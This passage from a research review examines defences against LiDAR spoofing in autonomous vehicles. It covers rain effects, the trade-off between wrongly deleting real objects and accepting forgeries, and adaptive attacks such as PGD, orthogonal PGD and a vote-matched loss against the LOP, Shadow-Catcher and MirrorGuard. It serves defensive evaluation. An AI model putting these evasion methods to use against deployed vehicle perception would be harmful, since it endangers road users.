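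If 12.95% of the 720 wrong deletions an hour in the example were within 10 metres, that would be about 93 an hour. The rise in the detector's AP on undisturbed scans does not rule this out, because AP gives a car at 6 metres the same weight as one at 60 metres.

The faster a vehicle is travelling, the more a distant error matters. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 93 metres from 120 km/h, not counting reaction time. At 120 km/h, a stationary car that the defence rejects at 60 metres is already inside the braking distance, so the vehicle can't stop in time even if a later scan corrects the error.

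*Shadow-Catcher* argues instead that most of its errors are less serious because the real object it flagged as fake had a larger object behind it, which the system still accepts. This argument works if both objects block the same path. If a pedestrian stands in the lane and the van behind is parked at the kerb, the vehicle could plan a path that avoids the van and hits the pedestrian.

Xiao and colleagues report only precision for pedestrians and cyclists, not recall or AP. With PointRCNN, precision for pedestrians rose from 47.08% without the LOP to 51.21% with the DGCNN version at B = 0.4. If the detector originally reported 47 real pedestrians and 53 false ones, deleting 8 false boxes would raise precision to 51.1%, but so would deleting 23 real pedestrians and 30 false ones. The rise in precision therefore doesn't show whether the defence keeps every real pedestrian or loses about half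 of them. Xiao and colleagues don't report recall for the Apollo test either.

### Rain changes what a real object looks like

Rain weakens the laser pulse on its way to an object and back. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, model the returning power as

P(z) = (ρ / z²) exp(−0.02 R^0.6 z)

where z is the distance in metres, ρ is the surface's reflectivity and R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. At 20 metres, the exponential factor is 0.35 in light rain of 5 mm/h and 0.05 in heavy rain of 30 mm/h. If the echo becomes too weak, the sensor records no point.

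In a simulation of a real car in front of two LiDAR sensors, heavy rain reduced the number of points the 64-beam sensor recorded on the car from 965 to 961 at 10 metres, and from 175 to 9 at 24 metres. The 16-beam sensor recorded 37 points on the car at 24 metres in clear weather and none in heavy rain.

A density test calibrated in dry weather would probably reject the car that the 64-beam sensor scanned at 24 metres in rain, because it would find only 5% of the expected points. Lowering the threshold enough to accept that car would also let through very sparse forgeries, and Capraru and colleagues could usually forge a car in their simulations with 20 points or fewer. Xiao and colleagues report no test of the LOP in rain, so it is unclear how the network, which was trained on KITTI, would classify such a car.

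A wet road causes a separate problem. The water film acts like a mirror and reflects the pulse away from the sensor, so the road seems to disappear from the scan. In heavy rain, Capraru and colleagues found that the number of ground points beyond 12 metres fell by more than 90%. This affects defences that rely on returns from the road, while unstable point counts affect those that compare scans:

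| Type of test | Effect of rain or a wet road | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration (CARLO) | Few returns from the road behind a forged car | Accepts forgeries |
| Shadow (Shadow-Catcher) | Empty patches of road resemble shadows | Accepts forgeries |
| Temporal (3D-TC2, ADoPT) | Objects gain and lose points between scans | Rejects real objects |
| Density | Distant real objects return too few points | Rejects real objects |

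CARLO measures the share of points that lie behind an object. For forged cars at 10 metres or more on a wet road, that share was at most about 10%, and usually zero when the forgery had 20 points or fewer. This is well below the upper limits of 70% to 90% for real objects, so CARLO would accept the forgeries. Shadow-Catcher also accepted forged cars as real.

Temporal tests are less reliable in rain because the rain rate changes quickly. The point count of a car at 13 metres varied between about 50 and 100 as the rain rate went from 40 to 10 mm/h, and Capraru and colleagues cite a measurement in which the rate rose from 2 to 12 mm/h in less than 30 seconds. A defender can raise the alarm threshold to tolerate such changes, but more forgeries will then pass.

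The evidence has gaps. Because the simulator doesn't model wet roads, the results for CARLO and Shadow-Catcher come from the researchers' earlier experiments, and the analysis of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT rests mainly on the argument that point counts are unstable. The shadow and penetration tests failed from about 10 metres onward, so they may still work against closer spoofed obstacles.

### Comparing the two kinds of harm

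Let q be the probability that a flagged object is forged, A the harm of accepting a forgery and D the harm of deleting a real object. Deletion does less expected harm than acceptance only if

qA > (1 − q)D

In the example with one attack per 1,000 hours, q/(1 − q) is 1/8,000. Deletion is worthwhile only if accepting a forged detection does over 8,000 times as much harm, on average, as deleting a real one. Many wrong deletions are harmless, because they last for one scan or affect a car in another street. A defence that deletes a detection only when a mistake would do little harm could therefore still be useful, but it would need more information than whether a box looks forged.

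*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulates both kinds of error by adding them directly to the detector's output, and measures how automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control respond. No collisions occurred in the highway tests without errors.

When the car ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, the vehicle crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. The collisions happened after the car reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A defence that wrongly rejects the car ahead in five consecutive scans could create the same gap in detection.

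A false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs but caused no collisions. Braking without a visible reason is still dangerous for the traffic behind. The gap to other traffic fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs, and the MirrorGuard simulations showed that such braking can cause a rear-end collision.

These results suggest that losing a real car ahead is the more dangerous error, but the percentages aren't accident rates, because Ganiuly and colleagues chose how long each error lasted. They also don't report how many runs with errors each figure covers. Their braking figures conflict too, since they report that deceleration without errors never exceeded 6.0 m/s² but also that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of baseline cases.

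A defence that alternates between accepting and rejecting the same car could also make the autonomous vehicle switch repeatedly between braking and accelerating. In the simulation, this happened in 52.4% of runs when detections came and went between frames.

### Responses other than deletion

The system can lower a suspicious box's confidence score instead of deleting the box. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes SimpleTrack, a tracker that keeps an existing track if a low-confidence detection matches it. Lowering the score would also help the Waymo baseline, which ignores only detections with scores below 0.2. A box lowered to 0.25 would add 0.25 to the track's score, whereas deleting the box would subtract 0.3.

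Autoware can already bar a source of detections from starting new tracks. A developer could send suspicious detections through such a channel, so that they only update existing tracks. This would protect the car ahead from a run of wrong rejections, but it would not help a cyclist who has just come out from behind a lorry and has no track yet.

Waiting before braking has a similar weakness. Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking, which cut false emergency stops by 63.7%. The rule worked well because most of the false obstacles that had triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, but a laser spoofer that holds a forged car in place for a second would pass it. At ten scans per second, the rule also delays braking for a real obstacle by at least 0.2 seconds, or 5.6 metres at 100 km/h. If a separate defence wrongly rejected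 the obstacle during those frames, the count would restart. IEEE Spectrum reports that in the Tempe crash, Uber's software delayed braking for one second to avoid overreacting to false alarms.

Slowing down reduces the harm of both errors. Ganiuly and colleagues made the vehicle slow down whenever detections became unstable. When a car disappeared, this lowered the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4%, but it also lengthened journeys by 6.8%. Going from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance by 36%. At one false alarm every five seconds, however, a vehicle that slowed for every alarm would hardly ever return to normal speed, so it would have to slow only for suspicious objects in or near its path.

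Shadows could provide a second source of evidence and reduce the number of alarms. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) searches for shadows and infers that there is an object in front of each one. In 7,480 KITTI scenes, it found 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects near the front of the vehicle. If the system kept every suspicious object that had a shadow, and wrongly rejected objects had shadows as often as others, the 720 wrong deletions an hour would fall to about 12. However, the system would also keep forgeries with enough points, because they cast a shadow in the scan too.

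Capraru and colleagues recommend combining LiDAR with radar and cameras. The benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together. A camera on the roof has almost the same view as the LiDAR beside it, so a van that hides most of a pedestrian from one does the same to the other.

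## Testing detection against attackers who know the defence

Researchers have tested most of these defences with attacks that predate them and so were not designed to evade them. On the road, attackers could learn to evade a defence by buying a car that carries it and studying its software. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to try to defeat it. Xiao and colleagues ran one against the LOP, which still removed between 41% and 72% of the forged cars. A stronger attack might have lowered those figures, and developers in other fields have often tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak.

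### Thirteen defences that passed their own tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The defences were meant to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong output. Almost all the developers had already run an adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence with well-known tools and pushed accuracy under attack well below the original claims. They note that developers commonly reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

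The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · normalise(∇L(xᵢ)))

Here L is the loss, a number the attacker wants to raise, and ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest. The constant α sets the step size, and Proj moves the input back inside the permitted limits. The Baseline attack on LiDAR detectors originally used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single such step.

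A sound test gives the attacker the structure, parameters and thresholds of the defence, and lets the attacker target the defence and the model together. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as deleting a point. An attacker can run the real step to see whether the attack works and use a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

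The loss must also match the defence's decision rule. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. In several of the tests they examined, an attack could have reached the highest possible loss without fooling the defence. Even with a good loss, the attacker needs enough optimisation steps, several starting points, and sometimes a search method that doesn't use gradients.

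A LiDAR test also has to account for the spoofer's physical limits on direction, timing and number of points. It will exaggerate the threat if it ignores these limits and understate it if it uses outdated ones. The attack has to succeed with the defence off. If it rarely does, a low success rate with the defence on may only mean that the attack was poor.

### Two point cloud defences that failed

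The four researchers behind CARLO, with Karl Koenig, applied these principles to point clouds in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. One target was the defence from *DUP-Net*, which puts outlier removal and an upsampling network in front of a classifier. Its developers had argued that attackers would struggle because the outlier removal has no gradient.

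The removal step only keeps or deletes points, so the attackers treated it as a mask and let the gradient flow through the points that remained. DUP-Net classified 86.3% of unaltered shapes correctly. Its accuracy under attack depended on how much of it the attack took into account:

| Parts included in the attack | DUP-Net's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 84.5% |
| Classifier and upsampling network | 74.7% |
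| Classifier, upsampling network and outlier removal | 0.0% |

The complete attack moved the points about twice as far as the attack on the classifier alone, but people could hardly see the difference. A plain PGD attack, which could shift each coordinate by up to 0.05 on shapes that span −1 to 1, also left accuracy at only 0.8%.

The other target, GvG-PointNet++, is more similar to the LOP because it checks local parts. It predicts the centre of the whole shape from each small group of points, and ignores any group whose prediction is more than 0.08 from the true centre. The developers had tested it against an attack whose loss contained only the classification error. Ignored groups pass on no gradient, so they gave that attack little guidance.

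The new attack used the loss

L = L_class − β L_centre

where L_class is the classification error, L_centre is the error of the predicted centres and β balances the two. Raising L causes a wrong classification while the local parts keep passing the check. With a limit of 0.16 on the overall displacement, accuracy fell to 4.4%, compared with 16.9% under the developers' attack. A different attack raised only the centre error, so that the network ignored most parts and had too little left to classify. It lowered accuracy to 4.1% under the same limit, and to 0.0% when each coordinate could shift by up to 0.05.

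Both attacks have an equivalent against the LOP. An attacker could forge a car whose parts pass the check, or disturb a real car so that its parts fail and the system deletes it. Xiao and colleagues tested only the forgery.

The precedent shows that a check on local parts can fail against an informed attacker. It does not establish how often a real spoofer would succeed on road scans, because its attackers could move every point of a single computer-designed shape in any direction.

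### The LOP's adaptive test

Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker the structure and parameters of both the detector and the LOP. They modified the Baseline attack to raise the detector's confidence and the LOP's score for the forged car at the same time, and replaced FGSM with the stronger PGD. The ranges below cover both networks and both boundary values, B = 0.5 and B = 0.6.

| Detector | ASR without LOP | ASR with LOP | Forged cars removed |
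|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 44.78–45.61% | 12.53–22.17% | 51–72% |
| PointRCNN | 8.56–8.78% | 3.25–5.14% | 41–62% |
| PV-RCNN | 12.53–12.58% | 5.58–6.58% | 47–56% |

Only one of the twelve combinations, the DGCNN version with B = 0.6 on PointPillars, removed more than 70% of the forged cars. The LOP also restored much of the detectors' precision. On PointRCNN, precision rose from about 55% to 74–78%, close to its level without an attack. On PV-RCNN, it rose from 28% to 60–64%, still well below the 73% measured without an attack.

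Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in ASR. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, but all eighteen success rates match whole multiples of 1/3,600 after rounding, which suggests 3,600 attempts per setting. With that many independent attempts, a rate of 12.5% would be accurate to about one percentage point. Attempts on similar scans are not fully independent, so the margin of error is probably wider.

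A bigger concern is that the attack was weak. Over 91% of attempts on PointRCNN failed without any defence, and the LOP lowered the success rate by only 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Sun and colleagues had already forged cars in over 80% of attempts on the same detector, using more than 60 points copied from real cars. They may have counted successes differently, but the gap is very large.

That attack, called Physical in the LOP experiments, has no optimisation stage, so Xiao and colleagues adapted Baseline instead. But an attacker can adapt a copying attack by selection, running many copied cars through the detector and the LOP on a computer and keeping those that pass both. Selection can also help an attacker who optimises forgeries. If each forgery had an independent 12.5% chance of working, an attacker who prepared 20 would have a 93% chance that at least one works, though in practice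 the successes may cluster in a few easy scenes. The researchers don't report how many starting points they used or whether they counted the best result per scene, so the published average doesn't show how often an attacker who makes many attempts would succeed.

The attacker was also still limited to 200 points, which ruled out the full-density copy that newer spoofers could replay on a VLP-16. The attacker could place the 200 points anywhere, but this may not make up for the limit, because 200 freely placed points could be much less useful than 2,000 realistically placed ones.

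### A loss that fits the vote

The LOP keeps a box if enough of its pillars are positive, but the paper doesn't define how the attack combined their scores. A simple average would be a poor loss, because the optimiser could keep raising the scores of pillars that already pass. Suppose a box covers ten pillars, B is 0.5, and a pillar counts as positive if its probability is above 0.5. The forged car then needs six positive pillars. The system would delete a box with five pillars at 0.99 and five at 0.45, which average 0.72, but keep one with six at 0.55 and four at 0.05, which average only 0.35.

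A consistent loss would follow the vote. If the box covers n pillars, it needs k = ⌊Bn⌋ + 1 positive ones. Let p₍ₖ₎ be the k-th highest pillar probability, c the detector's confidence in the forged car and T its threshold. Then

J = min(c − T, p₍ₖ₎ − 0.5)

is above zero exactly when the forged car passes both the detector and the LOP. The attack has to recalculate k at every step, because the detector may move or resize the box and so change the set of pillars that vote.

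Even this loss is difficult to optimise with gradients. When a point crosses from one pillar to the next, the input to both pillars changes abruptly, and the gradient does not capture this change. A search that tests candidates without using gradients could find forgeries that PGD misses.

### Whether the two goals conflict

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the LOP held up because of the "orthogonality" between fooling the detector and getting past the LOP, which makes it hard to optimise both. In the mathematical sense, orthogonality would help the attacker. If g_D is the gradient of the detector's confidence and g_L the gradient of the LOP's score, a small step η g_D changes the LOP's score by about

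η (g_D · g_L)

If the gradients are orthogonal, this product is zero, so the attacker can raise the detector's confidence without changing the LOP's score. The goals conflict only if the product is negative.

An attack method designed for this situation already existed. Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid adding the two goals together. Each step pursues one goal and leaves out any movement that would affect the other. For the LOP, a step that raises the detector's confidence would be

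g_D − (g_D · g_L / ‖g_L‖²) g_L

which leaves the LOP's score unchanged to a first approximation. With this technique, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four defences that try to detect altered inputs. The accuracy of the protected classifiers fell to 0%, and the defences detected none of the attacks.

The two goals can't conflict in general, since real cars satisfy both. They might conflict when the attacker has only 200 points, because the arrangement that works best against the detector may leave too few points in some pillars. Alternatively, the optimiser may have been too weak. Attacking the LOP alone with the same 200 points would help separate these explanations. If that attack also fails, the LOP is hard to fool with so few points, regardless of the detector. If it succeeds, measuring the angle between the two gradients during the joint attack would show whether the goals conflict.

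### Further tests of the LOP

A more realistic test would let the attacker change only the depth of each point. If the sensor's ray has direction b, a point at depth r lies at p = r b, and the useful part of the gradient is

dJ/dr = b · ∇J(p)

The test could add the measured timing errors at random and average the gradient over many draws, so that the attack doesn't rely on patterns too precise for a real laser to reproduce. Repeating the test with 200, 500, 1,000 and more points would show how many points it takes to defeat the LOP. It would also check the attack itself, because the success rate should climb towards 100% once the attacker has enough points to copy a whole car, and if it didn't, the problem would be in the optimiser.

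*LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for attacking LiDAR models, provides some of the tools for this kind of test. It includes white-box methods that move, remove or inject points. It also includes LiDAttack, a black-box method that generates new candidates from successful ones and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. These methods target the detector, so a tester would still have to add the LOP's decision to the attack's objective.

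Such a test should also include newer detectors. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found recent detectors as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as older ones. High-capacity detectors that divide space into small boxes were less robust to shifted coordinates than those that use pillars. A weak attack result against PointRCNN or PV-RCNN therefore doesn't show how the attack would affect current models.

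If a stronger attack got past the LOP, its developers could train it on the successful forgeries. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes this approach for networks that detect adversarial examples. At each stage of training, an attacker tries to fool both the classifier and the detection network. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such training fails if it uses a weak attack. The PointNet version of the LOP may have another weakness, because it keeps only the largest value of each feature. In the study that broke DUP-Net, replacing this step with a learned one that sorts the values beforehand raised the accuracy of adversarially trained PointNet under attack by 28.5 percentage points, to 47.0%.

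Training on forgeries would also remove one of the LOP's advantages, that it needs no examples of attacks. A network that learns to reject sparse forged parts at short range may reject more real cars half hidden behind a van.

### Corrupting the shadow of a real object

*Shadow-Catcher* considers an attacker who injects points into the empty region behind a real car or pedestrian to make the defence reject the object as spoofed.

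A single false point can trigger the alarm, so the real obstacle for the attacker is Shadow-Catcher's second step. Its classifier knows only the number of clusters in the shadow, N, and the average number of points per cluster, ρ. If the shadow held n₀ points before the attack and the attacker adds nₐ, the developers assume that

n₀ + nₐ = N × ρ

An attacker with 200 points and an empty shadow could make 10 clusters of 20 points or 20 clusters of 10. Each cluster needs at least 6 points, so the attacker can make at most 33.

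The developers compared the combinations possible with 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 points with the classifier's decision boundary. None made an empty shadow look like a ghost's, and they concluded that an attacker would need 200 points or more. They assumed that the attacker knows the boundary and can place every point perfectly. Because they checked the combinations directly, the result doesn't depend on how well an optimiser worked.

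However, the calculation assumes an empty shadow. Of the 2,202 real shadows the developers examined, 303 already contained clusters, so an attacker who chose an object with such a shadow might need fewer points. The safety margin also covers only about as many points as the best spoofer of 2020 could inject. The developers accept that no defence would be viable against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's point density.

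The Shadow-Catcher evaluation placed forged objects in random scenes without adapting them to the shadow test. An attacker who knew the defence would choose locations more carefully, since most of the forgeries that Shadow-Catcher missed were in places where the ground returned no points anyway. The 94% detection rate therefore applies to attackers who do not account for the shadow test.

### A mirror attacker who knows every parameter

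Bouferroum and colleagues compare seven methods for dealing with mirrors and reflections, and list a white-box test only for their own, MirrorGuard. Their attacker knows MirrorGuard's complete design and every threshold. The attacker also chooses the position, angle, size and surface of a reflective board, and which object it reflects, but cannot control how the vehicle drives.

MirrorGuard treats a phantom's darkness as evidence of an attack, so an attacker who knows this would look for a brighter object to reflect. A white car wasn't bright enough in one real recording, where its reflection in the board produced a phantom with only 0.135 times the reflectivity of its background, similar to the other phantoms. The researchers therefore raised the brightness of the phantom returns in the data.

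When phantom returns had about twice their recorded brightness, MirrorGuard removed 81.6% of them in simulation, down from 98.7%, and 89.3% on the real recordings, down from 96.3%. MirrorGuard still confirmed the phantom at the same scan as before in all 18 simulated drives. In closed-loop simulation, the unprotected vehicle stopped for the brighter phantom, which meets the requirement that an attack should work without the defence. The protected vehicle didn't stop in any of ten drives.

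For brighter phantoms, the researchers switch off all the darkness tests. This version removed 89.2% of the phantom returns on the real recordings, even at 100 times the recorded brightness, and the vehicle didn't stop in any of ten drives at 3.6 times the recorded brightness. The standard version normally keeps a structure whose reflectivity reaches 0.6 times the background's, about four times the level of the recorded phantoms. An operator would have to choose a version before knowing which attack to expect, and the version without darkness tests has about 7 percentage points lower recall on ordinary phantoms.

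The attacker can also try to make MirrorGuard remove returns from a real object by making a phantom appear beside it. In simulation, pedestrians lost no more than 7.2% of their returns, and cars no more than 1.2%. Even a car as dark as the phantom lost none if it stood at least 3 metres away. A pedestrian with 93% of the original returns should still be easy to detect.

In a third set of trials, the researchers made the board itself harder to find. Deleting three-quarters of its returns lowered the share of phantom returns removed to 88.97%. Halving the board's brightness had almost no effect.

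These trials mostly change one property at a time. A determined attacker would search for the worst combination, perhaps a small, dull board that reflects a bright object, but the paper reports no such search. The researchers also changed brightness only in simulations and recordings, without building a new physical attack.

Some forms of evasion would also weaken the attack. In the two fast simulated drives where MirrorGuard missed the phantom, the phantom appeared in only three scans, and Autoware's tracker reported it at most once. A curved or moving mirror may work better for the attacker, because MirrorGuard's geometry assumes a flat, stationary one.

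The calibration should also be tested, because MirrorGuard sets one of its thresholds at twice the highest score from a short stretch of driving. A phantom in view during that stretch would raise the threshold for later phantoms. The researchers avoided this by choosing a recording whose opening scans contained no phantoms. Since the calibration runs only once per sensor, a manufacturer could also keep phantoms out by running it at a controlled site.

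### The adaptive tests compared

Few other studies from 2025 and 2026 test a defence against forged obstacles in this way. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) argues that an adaptive attacker can get past simple filters by giving spoofed points the outline of a real object or keeping them consistent over time. Its experiments test a related task, estimating the area the LiDAR can see. A few spoofed points misled the traditional methods, and adversarial training made a neural network more resistant. Hyper3Def, which varies the detector to hinder attackers, was also tested against adaptive attacks, but it doesn't check individual obstacles.

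| Defence | Attacker's knowledge | Physical limits | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUP-Net | Complete | None specific to LiDAR | Move the points of a single shape | Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 0% |
| GvG-PointNet++ | Complete | None specific to LiDAR | Move points and deceive or trigger the check on local parts | Accuracy fell to about 4% at a displacement limit of 0.16 |
| LOP | Detector and LOP, with parameters | 200 points, placed anywhere | Raise the detector's and the LOP's scores together | ASR of 3–22%, compared with 9–46% without the LOP |
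| Shadow-Catcher | Complete | Fewer than 200 points, placed perfectly | Fill the empty shadow of a real object | No success |
| MirrorGuard | Every parameter | One flat, fixed board | Double the phantom's brightness | 89.3% of phantom returns removed from real recordings |
| MirrorGuard | Every parameter | One flat, fixed board | Place the phantom beside a real object | At most 7.2% of a pedestrian's returns lost |
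| MirrorGuard | Every parameter | One flat, fixed board | Hide three-quarters of the board's returns | 88.97% of phantom returns removed |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because they measure different things and the attackers had different goals. The Shadow-Catcher result comes from a calculation, while the others come from simulations or altered data.

Adaptive attacks on the sensor's own protection have gone further. Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting*, designed rapid laser pulses to get past a LiDAR's check on its own echoes, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later erased most of the attacked area on a sensor with this check. Both attacks remove real points rather than add a fake car. An equivalent test of the LOP would optimise a forged car against it, inject the pattern into a real VLP-16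 by laser and count how often the car gets past the LOP. Timing errors that shift each point by 10 centimetres might ruin a finely tuned pattern, but would probably matter much less for a dense copy of a real car.
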